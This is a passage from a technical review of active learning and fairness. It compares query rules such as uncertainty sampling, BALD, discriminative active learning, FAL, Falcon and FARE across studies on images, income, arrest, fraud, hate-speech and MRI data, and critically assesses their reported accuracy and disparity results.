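| | Rare colour: accuracy gap | Rare colour: accuracy | Colour linked to letter: accuracy gap | Colour linked to letter: accuracy |
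|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.7 points | 88.5% | 10.7 points | 87.2% |
| Random, colours balanced | 2.4 points | 90.7% | 10.3 points | 86.9% |
| BALD | 2.1 points | 94.1% | 3.6 points | 91.7% |

Balancing the colours roughly halved the gap where one colour was rare, but did almost nothing where colour was linked to letter. As with the bank's group B defaults, adding more typical examples does not help. If red usually means "a", the network needs red "d"s. BALD probably finds these because plausible models disagree about them. A model that has learned shapes predicts "d", while one that has learned colours predicts "a". Each experiment had only three runs, and the gaps in the linked data varied by two or three points between runs. The drop from 10.7 to 3.6 is still large enough to take seriously, but BALD's small advantage over balanced sampling in the rare-colour data is not.

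*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect in more realistic images. One data set shows land birds and waterbirds pasted onto photographs of land or water, with 95% of the birds in the expected setting. Mismatched pictures made up a far larger share of those picked by uncertainty sampling than of the pool. Compared with random sampling, uncertainty sampling raised accuracy on the mismatched pictures by 25 percentage points and average accuracy by 11. These pictures are the important ones to test because a model can often reach high overall accuracy by relying on the misleading feature, as *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains. On unedited photographs, in which people usually appeared with buildings rather than trees, the average gain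 was only 2 points.

These gains depended on pretraining the network on a large general collection of images. When Tamkin and colleagues trained the same kind of network from random settings, uncertainty sampling did no better than random sampling, and sometimes worse. They suggest that pretraining gives the network separate features for bird and background, and they found that a simple classifier could tell the two apart much more easily in the pretrained network. Without separate features, the network's uncertainty can't reflect ambiguity about whether the bird or the background matters. The network in the coloured-letter experiment was also pretrained.

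### Incomes of men and women

Van Liebergen, Schaaphok and Sileno (2024), in *ReSGrAL*, got a much less encouraging result from the Adult Income data, a standard dataset on people's education, work and income. They used 45,222 records, hid whether each person's income was high or low, and trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict it. They measured demographic parity as the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income. They averaged their main results over 30 splits of the data.

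Uncertainty sampling could raise this disparity faster than it raised accuracy, and at some points the disparity exceeded that of the full data set. A developer who stopped labelling early, as active learning is meant to allow, could therefore end up with a more unequal model than one who had labelled everything. Van Liebergen and colleagues also found that the disparity increased within some occupations and decreased within others.

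Van Liebergen and colleagues propose a remedy called Representative SubGroup Active Learning (ReSGrAL). The developer first divides the pool into subgroups that may matter for fairness. The study used 13 occupations because occupation is correlated with gender. The query rule then picks the most informative person in each subgroup, so each round adds 13 labels. With uncertainty sampling as the query rule, ReSGrAL was about as accurate as plain uncertainty sampling and had a lower disparity. After 200 labels, its disparity was 0.175, compared with 0.275 for a rule that picks people typical of the pool. Van Liebergen and colleagues call the effects modest but consistent.

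A variant called Fair ReSGrAL lets the developer set a limit on the disparity, here 0.3. When the disparity in an occupation exceeds that limit, the rule switches to picking people in that occupation whose labels should reduce it. Overall, Fair ReSGrAL did about as well as plain ReSGrAL, which suggests that the quotas accounted for most of the benefit. It needed about a hundredth of the computing time of an earlier rule with an explicit fairness term.

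### Why the results conflict

The most obvious difference is in the measure. Of the 200 loan applicants in the earlier example, 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. A model that rejects everyone satisfies demographic parity, but it correctly classifies only 40% of group A and 60% of group B, an accuracy gap of 20 points. The flawless model described earlier has no accuracy gap but misses demographic parity by 20 points. A good query rule moves a model quickly from rejecting everyone towards perfect prediction, so it will tend to narrow the accuracy gap and widen the parity gap.

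Some of the rise in the income data may therefore have happened just because the model was learning, but that doesn't easily explain how the disparity exceeded that of the full data set. Elie and colleagues show how this can happen with a simple example. They drew points from two overlapping clouds, one for each class, and put 90% of one class in one group and 90% of the other class in the other group. The model's inputs included each point's group as well as its position. They measured unfairness as the difference between the two groups' shares of the correct predictions for a class, a stand-in for demographic parity.

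With random sampling, the model reached 86.6% accuracy and an unfairness of 0.77. With entropy sampling, it reached 90.3% and 0.95. A perfectly accurate model would have an unfairness of 0.8, because the classes are split 90 to 10. A model that ignored the positions and predicted from the group alone would have 90% accuracy and an unfairness of 1. So entropy sampling brought the model close to one that uses only the group. This happened even though, according to Elie and colleagues, entropy sampling had picked more of the rare combinations of group and class and so made the training set more balanced.

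Another possible explanation is that the letters had clean labels, while the income records reflect a history of unequal pay, even if they record it accurately. The evidence for this explanation is weak. Entropy sampling increased the disparity in the two clouds even though their labels were correct. Van Liebergen and colleagues also ran their rules on an invented staff database and built in a historical bias by marking women in one part of the data as fraudulent more often than men. Accuracy and unfairness moved together under active learning in that database, without the pattern they saw in the income data.

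They suspect instead that the complexity of the real data is the cause, since their invented data had little noise and few correlations. That explanation doesn't fit the other studies well, because uncertainty sampling increased the disparity on two clouds of points, which are about as simple as data can be, and reduced it on photographs, which are complex.

A more important factor seems to be whether the group helps to predict the label once the model has learned the other features. A letter's shape determines which letter it is, so a network that has learned shapes gains nothing from colour. Likewise, a network that has learned to recognise the birds gains nothing from the background. But where two clouds of points overlap, a point's position leaves its label uncertain, and knowing the group reduces that uncertainty. Education and working hours don't fully determine income either, and gender,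 or an occupation correlated with it, may help to predict it. In such cases, a rule designed to improve accuracy will tend to teach the model to use the group. This explanation fits all four studies, but it remains a conjecture because none of them varied the group's predictive value while holding everything else fixed.

Uncertainty sampling does not always widen the parity gap on real data. Elie and colleagues also used records of about 30,000 French car insurance policies to predict whether the policyholder had a garage. Averaged over 15 runs, entropy sampling produced a better model than random sampling with about the same disparity between men and women, although some other query rules produced larger disparities.

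Even when no groups are compared, the choice of measure can determine whether active learning looks better or worse than random sampling. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, compared uncertainty sampling with random sampling on three public data sets with clean labels. Uncertainty sampling improved balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) on all three, but on one it lowered the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. If the model were screening for a disease, it would find fewer patients for the same number of false alarms.

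### Uncertainty in the wrong part of the image

A query rule can also favour the wrong group because it measures uncertainty in the wrong place. Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation*, trained a network to outline the left caudate, a small structure deep in the brain, on synthetic MRI scans. They generated 312 scans in each of two versions. Half the scans had an extra deformation that made the caudate harder to outline, and these formed the harder group. The difference between the groups was strong in one version and weak in the other. The labelled set started with 10 scans, split 50/50, 80/20 or 20/80 between the groups, and grew four scans at a time to 86.

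Averaging entropy over the whole scan gave the worst results for fairness, and often for accuracy too. It tended to add scans from the easier group, probably because most of a scan has nothing to do with the caudate, and ordinary variation elsewhere in the brain outweighed uncertainty about the caudate itself. Measuring entropy only in and around the predicted caudate tended to add scans from the harder group and reduced the disparity, even though the rule still had no information about groups. Adding a weight for the group with worse results reduced the disparity further, in the strong version to about a quarter of its level under whole-scan entropy. Random sampling was often the most accurate rule overall, but left larger disparities.

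Danaee and colleagues also trained networks on fixed sets of 126 scans to see which mix was fairest. They scored each outline by its overlap with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training scans (strong version) | Harder group | Easier group |
|---|---|---|
| Half from each group | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Harder group only | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Easier group only | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Training only on the harder group gave the smallest gap between the groups, and the paper concludes that the harder group works as a "fairness anchor". But the gap shrank mostly because the easier group's score dropped by 0.05, while the harder group's rose by only 0.01, and few hospitals would accept that trade. When the difference between the groups was weak, training only on the harder group changed little, with both groups scoring 0.90, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 for the balanced set.

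### Starting sets that are already skewed

Most of the starting sets so far have been fairly representative, but real ones often aren't. The evidence on whether active learning corrects unrepresentative starting sets is mixed. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* cites one earlier study in which the choice of starting set made no difference, and another in which active learning beat random sampling when the starting set was most unbalanced.

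In *Interpretable Active Learning*, Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017) studied how long the effects of a starting set last. They used records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and a model that predicted whether each would be arrested again within two years. They drew 150 random starting sets of 400 people and, starting from each set, used uncertainty sampling to choose 1,500 more people to label. Their measure, "uncertainty bias", compares how often the model is confident about members of a group with how often it is confident about everyone else. If it is confident about 40% of the group and 60% of everyone else, the bias against that group is $1-0.4/0.6$, or about 0.33.

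When a starting set gave a racial group a larger uncertainty bias, that group tended to have a larger bias after the 1,500 queries too. The model also remained less confident about Black people than about white or Hispanic people, although Black people were the largest group in the data. Phillips and colleagues conclude that developers should correct a starting set before they begin active learning. This is sensible advice, but the initial bias accounted for only 12% to 26% of the variation in the final bias within each racial group. The study also measured confidence, not accuracy, and a model may be less confident about a group simply because the recorded features predict that group's outcomes less well.

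Active learning did much better in a simulation of fraud detection where the starting data was badly skewed but every label was correct (*Look and You Will Find It*, 2023). Weerts, Theunissen and Willemsen had in mind cases like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority checked people without Dutch nationality more closely and wrongly accused many of them of fraud. If investigators look harder at one group, they find more fraud there, and a model trained on their findings directs them back to that group.

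The researchers used computer-generated card transactions in which exactly 10% of men's and 10% of women's transactions were fraudulent. But in the training data for their main test, the fraud rate was 30% for one sex and 5% for the other. Each simulated day brought 3,340 new transactions. Investigators could check 5% of them, or 167, and the developers retrained the model on everything found so far. With no exploration, investigators checked only the transactions the model rated most suspicious. In the other runs, they set aside 10%, 25% or 50% of the checks for transactions chosen at random or by uncertainty sampling.

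Without exploration, the model kept sending investigators to the over-checked group, although the problem was milder when they could check more transactions. A small amount of random exploration spread the checks more evenly between the sexes but did not improve the predictions. This is unsurprising because 10% of the checks is about 17 transactions a day, of which fewer than two would be fraudulent. Uncertainty sampling found both fraudulent and honest transactions in both groups, and over the 25 days it reduced the gaps in false positives and false negatives, especially with more exploration.

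In theory, selection can repair this kind of fault, because the problem was the mix of examples rather than the labels. Weerts and colleagues call the results preliminary. They did not repeat the runs to measure random variation, and they assumed that investigators never make mistakes, which rules out label bias.

### A search that misses part of what it is looking for

*Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) gives the most detailed test of a skewed starting set. It studies rare categories of text, for which developers usually find the first examples by keyword search. A keyword can skew the set in ways that are hard to foresee. For news about contraception, "the pill" is too ambiguous and "birth control" looks precise, but articles that use the phrase "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives.

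In the main experiment, the category was hate speech directed at a religious group, which made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments. The starting set had 50 ordinary comments and 50 examples of hate speech against Muslims. It had no hate speech against Jews, Christians, Hindus or four other groups, although this made up more than half of the category. Over ten rounds, each query rule picked 1,000 more comments. The researchers then measured how much of the hate speech against these missing groups the trained model could recognise in new comments. They ran a similar test on news articles, with world news in the starting set and sports news missing, and repeated each test 25 times.

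They compared random sampling with eight query rules. Least confidence is the same as ordinary uncertainty sampling when there are two classes. It and BALD work as described earlier, and core-set is Sener and Savarese's coverage rule. BADGE picks a varied batch of comments whose labels would change the model a lot. Contrastive active learning picks comments that resemble labelled ones but get different predictions. The remaining rules are discriminative active learning and two variants that try to balance the batch between comments the model predicts are hate speech and those it doesn't. In the table, recall is the share of the relevant texts that the model finds, and F1 combines recall and precision into one score that is low if either is low.

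| Query rule | Hate speech: F1 | Hate speech: recall, missing groups | Hate speech: recall, Muslims | News: F1 | News: recall, missing sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 17% | 49% | 0.41 | 56% |
| Least confidence | 0.06 | 2% | 10% | 0.73 | 90% |
| BALD | 0.10 | 9% | 23% | 0.68 | 87% |
| Core-set | 0.10 | 16% | 30% | 0.69 | 90% |
| BADGE | 0.12 | 10% | 22% | 0.71 | 91% |
| Contrastive | 0.12 | 14% | 20% | 0.70 | 86% |
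| Discriminative | 0.16 | 55% | 53% | 0.63 | 91% |
| Discriminative, balanced (1) | 0.18 | 37% | 34% | 0.67 | 91% |
| Discriminative, balanced (2) | 0.14 | 12% | 29% | 0.72 | 90% |

The skewed start hardly mattered on the news articles. Every active learning rule recovered most of the sports news, probably because a few labelled sports articles are enough for a model to recognise the rest. On hate speech, least confidence found 2% of the missing groups' comments, while discriminative active learning found 55%.

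Much of this difference doesn't show in the overall scores. Least confidence also has the lowest F1, so a developer would know that something had gone wrong. But discriminative active learning, random sampling and BADGE have F1 scores of 0.16, 0.13 and 0.12, none significantly below the best. Their recall on the missing groups is 55%, 17% and 10%.

Silcock and Löwe explain the failure of least confidence in the same way as the missed cluster of market traders: the model is confident that attacks on other religions are not hate speech, so the rule rarely picks them. Their counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Least confidence picked 69 hateful comments, of which 39%, or about 27, were about the missing groups. Random sampling would be expected to find only about eight comments about those groups, yet the model trained on a random sample recognised far more of the missing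 hate speech. The least-confidence model also found just 10% of the hate speech against Muslims, which it had been trained on from the start. Even when the starting set covered all the religions, it found only 5% of the hate speech overall. It seems that training on so many borderline comments made the model less likely to label any comment as hate speech, whichever group it targeted.

### How discriminative active learning works

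Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Discriminative Active Learning*, start from the idea that a good labelled set should look like the pool. They train a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell labelled examples from unlabelled ones. For each example $x$ it estimates

$$\hat P(\text{unlabelled}\mid\Psi(x)),$$

where $\Psi(x)$ is the main model's internal representation of the example, a list of numbers that summarises its features. The rule picks the examples with the highest values. If the discriminator can easily tell that a comment came from the unlabelled pool, then nothing much like it is in the labelled set yet. Once the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart, the labelled set represents the pool.

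To avoid a batch of near-copies, the rule picks a small part of the batch, marks those examples as labelled, retrains the discriminator and picks the next part. Nobody has to label anything between steps, because the discriminator uses only which examples have been chosen, not their labels. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz found that 10 to 20 steps worked well. People label the full batch at the end, and the developers then retrain the main model.

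For the hate speech task, this rule has an advantage over uncertainty sampling because it doesn't use the main model's predicted probabilities. It can select a comment attacking Hindus that looks unlike anything in the labelled set, even if the main model gives it a 99% probability of being harmless. But the rule does use the main model's representation, so it could still miss a group that the representation fails to separate from the rest.

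Core-set also ignores the model's predictions, but it recovered only 16% of the missing hate speech. It aims for coverage, so it picks many unusual examples from sparse regions, whereas discriminative active learning should keep the ratio of labelled to unlabelled examples about the same in crowded and sparse regions. Silcock and Löwe say their experiments do not explain why this difference had such a large effect on the results.

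Discriminative active learning did better than its theory predicts. A labelled set that matched the pool would contain about eight hateful comments about the missing groups, but the method picked 94. It picked only seven about Muslims, which makes sense because the starting set already had 50. Why it picked so many about the other groups is unclear, so it is hard to know whether the result will carry over to other tasks. In the original tests on images of digits and everyday objects, Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz found that it performed about as well as the best existing methods, none of which was clearly better than uncertainty sampling when batches were large.

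The rule was less efficient. On the news articles, it found 83 relevant articles while least confidence found 219, and its model was less precise. Even on hate speech, precision was below 0.2 for every rule, so more than four in five flagged comments were false alarms. Discriminative active learning also performed poorly for some religions, with recall averaging 17% on the worst-served group. That figure is rough because the test data had only 63 comments about the missing groups and only one about Mormons.

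Silcock and Löwe could measure recall on the missing groups because they had removed those groups themselves. A developer who starts from a keyword search doesn't know what it missed. They would see only the F1 scores, which give little reason to prefer discriminative active learning to random sampling.

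## Query rules designed for fairness and their benchmark tests

Someone has to define fairness before a developer can build it into a query rule, and the definition determines who gets labelled next. In the earlier bank example, the model approves 52 of the 100 applicants in group A and 38 of the 100 in group B. If the bank wants demographic parity, it needs labels that will raise approvals in group B or lower them in group A. If it wants equal opportunity, it has nothing to fix, because the model approves 80% of the good borrowers in both groups. If it wants to improve predictions for the group with the higher error rate, it should label more of group A, where 16% of predictions are wrong, compared with 14% in group B.

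Researchers proposed most rules of this kind between 2020 and 2024, often to fix a fault in an earlier one.

### Drawing from the worst-served group

The simplest approach is to find the group with the highest loss and take the next example from it. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, repeat three steps:

1. They measure the current model's average loss on each group, using a labelled comparison set.
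2. They draw an example from the group with the highest loss.
3. They adjust the model slightly to fit that example, and return to step 1.

The goal is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. It avoids a problem with demanding equal error rates, which a developer can achieve simply by making the model worse for the group it serves best. Writers on law and ethics call this "levelling down". Under the min-max goal, a group's results should get worse only if that helps the worst-off group.

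For logistic regression and other models with a convex loss, Abernethy and colleagues prove that the highest group loss approaches the lowest achievable value. The gap between the two shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. A further error depends on the size of the smallest group in the comparison set. If the bank's comparison set has only 40 files from group B, the bank can't reliably tell which group is worse off, however long the rule runs.

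Some groups are also harder to predict. If group B's incomes are so irregular that no model can get its error below 18%, while group A's is already 10%, the rule will keep drawing from group B indefinitely. Abernethy and colleagues call this a reasonable concern and propose drawing from the whole population with some probability $p$ and from the worst-served group otherwise. With $p$ at one half and groups of equal size, a quarter of the examples would come from group A. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, found another reason not to look only at the worst group. A purely greedy rule can settle on the wrong mix, so it has to keep exploring. Their proof assumes that exactly one mix of groups equalises the losses, which they admit may not always hold.

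In tests by Abernethy and colleagues on two datasets, one covering drug use among 1,885 people and the other crime in 1,994 communities, the rule lowered the worst-served group's loss, as intended, while the other groups' losses typically rose. On 101,766 hospital records, it predicted readmission with fewer errors for the two oldest age groups than ordinary training did. Two other min-max methods did about as well. But every example in these tests already had a label, and the rule only chose which ones the model should learn from next. The results show that changing the mix of training examples can help the worst-served group, but not how much labelling the rule saves.

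### Adding an expected gain to entropy

Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan (2021), in *Fair Active Learning*, look at individual candidates instead of whole groups. Their rule, FAL, gives each candidate $x$ the score

$$\alpha\,H(x)+(1-\alpha)\Big(F(C)-\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,F(C_{x,k})\Big).$$

Here $H(x)$ is the entropy, $C$ is the current model and $F$ is the disparity measure the developer chooses. $C_{x,k}$ is the model that would result from adding $x$ to the training data with label $k$. The developer also sets $\alpha$, from 0 (only fairness counts) to 1 (only entropy counts).

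The sum covers each possible label because the candidate's true label is not yet known. Suppose the bank's approval gap is 14 points and the candidate is a group B applicant with a predicted 60% chance of repaying. The rule retrains the model twice, once with each label. The gap would fall to 10 points if the label were "repaid" and rise to 16 if it were "defaulted". The expected gap is $0.6\times10+0.4\times16=12.4$ points, so the expected gain is 1.6 points.

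Anahideh and colleagues rescale both terms to run from 0 to 1 before combining them. If this applicant's rescaled entropy is 0.9 and the rescaled expected gain is 0.5, then with $\alpha=0.6$ the score is $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.5=0.74$. An applicant exactly at the decision boundary, with an entropy of 1 but a gain of 0.2, scores lower, at 0.68, although plain uncertainty sampling would have picked that applicant first.

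This retraining takes a lot of computation. One of the test pools has about 3,500 people, so the rule trains some 7,000 models to choose a single label, and about 1.3 million to choose 200. A faster version, FAL Nested, shortlists the most uncertain candidates (64, for example) and calculates the expected gain only for those. Shortlisting loses little, because in practice many candidates have an entropy close to 1 and are about equally useful for accuracy. A shortcut for linear models favours examples that would weaken the link between the label and any feature that both correlates with the group and has a large weight in the model. It runs orders of magnitude faster but reduces the disparity less.

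To raise approvals in group B, the bank needs to find people who repaid even though the model would have rejected them, and the model assigns these labels a low probability. Often the label shows that the person did not repay, which doesn't help. Anahideh and colleagues therefore tried adding a second copy of an example whenever its label reduced the disparity. This version, Nested-Append, did best in their tests, though part of its success presumably comes from the extra weight on those examples rather than from better selection.

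The tests used two data sets common in this literature, the Adult income data and the Broward County arrest records that Phillips and colleagues used. The arrest records are usually called COMPAS, after the risk score that courts applied to the people in them. Each run started with six labels and stopped at 200, and the researchers averaged the results over 30 random splits. With $\alpha=0.6$, FAL reduced the dependence of predictions on race or sex well below its level under random sampling or plain entropy, at comparable accuracy. Training a classifier with a fairness constraint, on either random or uncertain examples, did not achieve this.

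FAL also requires the group membership of every candidate. That is enough to calculate demographic parity on the unlabelled pool. Measures such as equal opportunity also need true outcomes, so Anahideh and colleagues propose first labelling a small random sample and measuring the disparity on it. This uses up labels and gives a noisy estimate.

Two related methods came soon after. The first, PANDA, learns its query rule from data. An inner loop trains a classifier on the chosen examples, and an outer loop adjusts the rule to balance accuracy and fairness. Fajri, Saxena and colleagues (2023) note in *FAL-CUR* that PANDA's accuracy was promising but that it was no fairer than an existing method for fair training. Their rule sorts uncertain candidates into clusters whose mix of groups resembles that of the whole data, then picks uncertain, representative people from each. On four data sets,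 with 180 labels per batch (about what a person managed in an hour in an earlier experiment), they report that it improved equalized odds by 15% to 20% over the best competing method, with stable accuracy.

### How much the goal itself costs

Elie and colleagues add fairness with less computation by adjusting the model's predicted probabilities to satisfy demographic parity, then calculating entropy from the adjusted probabilities. They tested this on the two overlapping clouds of points described earlier, where plain entropy sampling had raised unfairness from 0.77 to 0.95. Their method lowered unfairness to 0.60, but accuracy dropped from 90.3% to 81.5%. When they also used the adjusted probabilities for the final predictions, unfairness fell to 0.09 and accuracy to 62.2%.

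That last figure is close to the best possible under exact parity, so it isn't a failure of the method. In these data, 90% of one group and 10% of the other belong to the positive class. If a model predicts "positive" for 50 of 100 people in each group, it gets at least 40 of the 90 positives wrong in the first group and at least 40 of the 90 negatives wrong in the second. Any number from 10 to 90 gives the same minimum of 80 errors in 200 predictions, so exact parity limits accuracy to 60%.

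Results can be better on real data. When Elie and colleagues used fair selection with an ordinary model on the French car insurance policies, they got better predictions and a smaller disparity between men and women than with random sampling. Adding the adjustment at the prediction stage removed almost all of the disparity with a slight loss in performance, even when they had chosen the training examples at random.

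### Choosing by group and by label

*FALCON* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) targets combinations of group and label. If the model approves too few people in group B, the bank can correct this by adding group B repayers or group A defaulters to the training data. If the goal is equal opportunity and repayers in group B are approved at a lower rate than those in group A, only adding group B repayers helps.

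Again, the label is unknown in advance, so Falcon uses trial and error. It picks someone from the right group and gets the label, but holds the example back from training if the label isn't the one it needs. This is wasteful. In one test, Falcon held back about 2,900 of the 4,000 examples it had labeled. Tae and colleagues argue that training on those examples would have made the disparity worse, and that the developer can still use them later.

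A group B applicant whom the model predicts will default would change the model more by repaying than one it predicts will repay, but is also less likely to repay. Falcon handles this trade-off with five policies, which pick candidates whose predicted chance of having the wanted label is closest to 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% or 30%. The best policy differs between data sets and can change during labelling, so Falcon chooses among them with a bandit algorithm, which tries the policies to learn which works best while using the good ones as often as possible. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler with limited coins faces the same problem.

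The bandit picks policy $i$ with probability

$$p_i=(1-\gamma)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}+\frac{\gamma}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of policies, $w_i$ is the policy's current weight and $\gamma$ sets how much exploration continues regardless. After labelling a batch, Falcon measures how much fairer the model has become on a labelled validation set, and turns this into a reward $r$ between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the weight of the chosen policy by $e^{\gamma r/(p_iK)}$. With five equally weighted policies and $\gamma=0.1$, a reward of 0.5 raises the weight by about 5%. Neighbouring policies get half the credit, because they tend to produce similar results. A separate setting, $\lambda$, decides how often Falcon labels for fairness at all. The rest of the time it uses ordinary entropy.

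Tae and colleagues compared Falcon with FAL and with D-FA²L, which trains a separate model for each group and requests labels for the people on whom those models disagree. They collected 4,000 labels on three sets of US survey records and 200 on COMPAS, ran each test ten times, and tuned every method to be as fair as possible. These are the remaining gaps in demographic parity, in percentage points.

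| | Before labelling | FAL | D-FA²L | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long commute, by gender | 78.8 | 84.0 | 76.3 | 3.4 |
| Employment, by disability | 75.2 | 72.5 | 74.8 | 35.5 |
| Income, by race | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.9 | 18.4 |
| Rearrest (COMPAS), by gender | 63.5 | 60.8 | 62.7 | 13.9 |

Falcon's accuracy fell by up to 12 points. It was also much faster than FAL, taking 126 seconds on the commuting data against 1,420.

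Nearly all of the improvement comes from trial and error, the step that holds labels back. On the commuting data, the gap was 86 points with plain entropy, 11 with trial and error but no bandit, and 3 with the full method. On the employment data, adding trial and error to FAL reduced the gap from 72.5 to 50 points.

Falcon therefore selects examples after seeing their labels, which no ordinary query rule can do. Suppose half of the group B applicants at some income level repay. If the bank labels 100 of them, an ordinary rule adds 50 repayers and 50 defaulters. To raise approvals in group B, Falcon adds only the 50 repayers. This is an effective way to raise approvals, but it deliberately creates selection bias. The model trains only on people at that income level who repaid, so its predicted chances of repayment will be too high.

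The test data also made the improvements look larger. Tae and colleagues found that the original data were not heavily biased, so a few labels were enough to produce a nearly fair classifier and the methods were hard to tell apart. They therefore removed or added people to increase the imbalance. In the resulting commuting data, 14% of one sex and 62% of the other have a long commute, so a model that predicted every case correctly would show a gap of 48 points. Falcon's gap of 3 points is possible only if the model contradicts the records of many people. Whether that is desirable depends on why the records differ between groups. Tae and colleagues give the example of a company whose past hires were mostly men, where matching the records would be the wrong goal. That objection seems harder to apply to commuting times, where matching the records means predicting correctly how long people travel.

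Falcon's labelling budget also excludes the labels it started with. On the commuting data, it started with labels for 2,446 people for training and another 2,446 for validation, which together exceed the 4,000 labels it then acquired.

### A limit that should hold on the population

A disparity measured on a few hundred people can be far from the true one. If the bank has labels for 20 good borrowers in each group, and the true approval rate for good borrowers is 80% in both, the standard error of the measured difference is nearly 13 percentage points. A model can easily look fair by chance, and a training procedure that searches for fair-looking models will tend to select models that do.

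Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes*, designed their method, FARE, around this problem. The developer sets a limit on the disparity, and the method should produce the most accurate model that respects the limit on the population and not just on the labelled sample. After a first random batch, each round goes as follows:

1. FARE trains ten classifiers under the fairness limit. Each one sees a slightly corrupted copy of the labelled data, in which every label has a 10% chance of being flipped.
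2. It draws about half of the next batch from people on whom these classifiers disagree, since their labels should do most for accuracy.
3. It draws the other half equally from the two groups, so that it can measure the disparity well even if one group is small.
4. It adds the new labels, with importance weights to undo the uneven sampling.

When the budget runs out, FARE trains the final model under a stricter limit than the developer set. If the developer's limit is 10 points, FARE uses $0.1-1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of labels. The stricter limit is therefore 5 points with 400 labels and zero with 100.

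The case for this margin is mostly experimental. On the drug-use data, for instance, FARE met the limit only when the margin was added. Camilleri and colleagues acknowledge that the bound they prove does not exactly justify $1/\sqrt n$. If good borrowers from each group make up a quarter of the sample, it would take roughly 190,000 labels under that bound to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the measured gap in true positive rates is within 10 points of the real one. Such bounds assume the worst case.

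They tested FARE on six data sets, using logistic regression and a limit of 10 points on the gap in true positive rates. As a baseline, they chose examples at random and trained under the same limit. Each cell gives accuracy, then the gap in points. Most figures are averages over 100 runs, but PANDA's come from 50 because it is slow.

| | FARE | PANDA | FAL | FAL-CUR | Random, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
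| Drug use | 83.1%, 9.8 | 79.0%, 13.1 | 83.2%, 14.4 | 82.2%, 16.0 | 82.5%, 10.0 |
| Bank marketing | 81.5%, 4.2 | 80.1%, 5.4 | 81.3%, 4.7 | 79.2%, 3.2 | 81.3%, 4.7 |
| German credit | 66.8%, 9.7 | 66.4%, 6.9 | 67.2%, 12.4 | 63.7%, 13.0 | 66.6%, 10.4 |
| Adult income | 83.6%, 6.5 | 76.6%, 10.9 | 83.2%, 10.2 | 80.8%, 9.7 | 83.1%, 6.8 |
| COMPAS | 64.3%, 8.8 | 57.8%, 11.0 | 66.6%, 30.4 | 66.8%, 33.4 | 64.6%, 9.9 |
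| Community crime | 95.9%, 5.5 | 91.4%, 14.5 | 95.5%, 6.6 | 94.7%, 10.7 | 95.0%, 7.4 |

FARE is the only method that meets the fairness limit on every data set, but random sampling with the same limit never misses it by more than half a point, and its accuracy is at most 0.9 points below FARE's. Most of the fairness must therefore come from how the researchers trained the model rather than from which people they chose to label. Active selection saved labels on three of the six data sets, where FARE needed between 50% and about 70% as many labels as random sampling to reach the same accuracy. It made little difference on two others.

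These results contradict those of Anahideh and colleagues, who found that fair training on random examples didn't help. The two studies constrained different measures and used different training methods, and Camilleri and colleagues added the safety margin, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Elie and colleagues' insurance results agree with the table. A bank that wants to meet a particular limit should probably start with a constraint on training, then use the query rule to meet the limit with fewer labels.

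Drawing equally from both groups matters most when one group is tiny. Camilleri and colleagues tested this on an artificial data set with 10,000 people in one group and 100 in the other. The equal draw reduced FARE's gap from 12.3 points to 9.5, compared with 40 for FAL. But FAL classified 90% of people correctly and FARE only 59%, because no single straight boundary can classify both groups well. To meet the fairness limit for a group that made up 1% of the data, the model became little better than guessing for nearly everyone. A min-max goal would not have required this levelling down.

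Camilleri and colleagues also criticise competing methods for starting with large labelled data sets, such as 3,000 labels for PANDA on the Adult data. The criticism is fair for PANDA and also applies to Falcon. They extend it to FAL, although Anahideh and colleagues describe starting from six labels.

### The same few data sets

Almost all of these studies use COMPAS, but each uses a different version. Anahideh and colleagues compared races on 5,875 records, and Fajri and colleagues did the same on 4,483. Camilleri and colleagues compared men with women on 5,278 records, as did Tae and colleagues on about 4,100 records that they had made more unequal. A method that does well on one version may do badly on another, which may help explain why FAL looks successful in its own paper but leaves a gap of 30 points in the table above.

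The Adult data come from the 1994 US census, and logistic regression is the usual model. Researchers use these data because others did, which makes results easier to compare. That is a sensible reason to include the data, but not to rely on them. Some researchers have used the French insurance policies, British students' exam results and more recent US survey records, but these are also tables of people with a handful of recorded attributes. The studies also treat the recorded labels as correct. Abernethy and colleagues warn that if the labels are wrong, a rule that reduces errors can produce a model that reproduces the labels' bias.

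### Penalising what the data teach

Most of these rules need each candidate's group before deciding whether to label that candidate. Many organisations don't have that information, or have legal reasons to be careful with it. EU insurers, for example, have not been allowed to set premiums by gender since December 2012. *FairBED* (2026) assumes that the developer learns a person's group only along with the label, as in a survey that asks about both. The researchers also try to make the data set fair, rather than a particular model.

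They start by imagining a "fair world" in which the group tells you nothing about the outcome once you know a person's other relevant features. Real data may teach a model otherwise. Suppose that two loan applicants have identical records except that one belongs to group A and the other to group B, and that a model trained on the data gives them a 70% and a 50% chance of repaying. The data have taught the model a direct effect of group membership. FairBED tries to collect data that teach as little of this as possible while still being useful for prediction. Its score has the form

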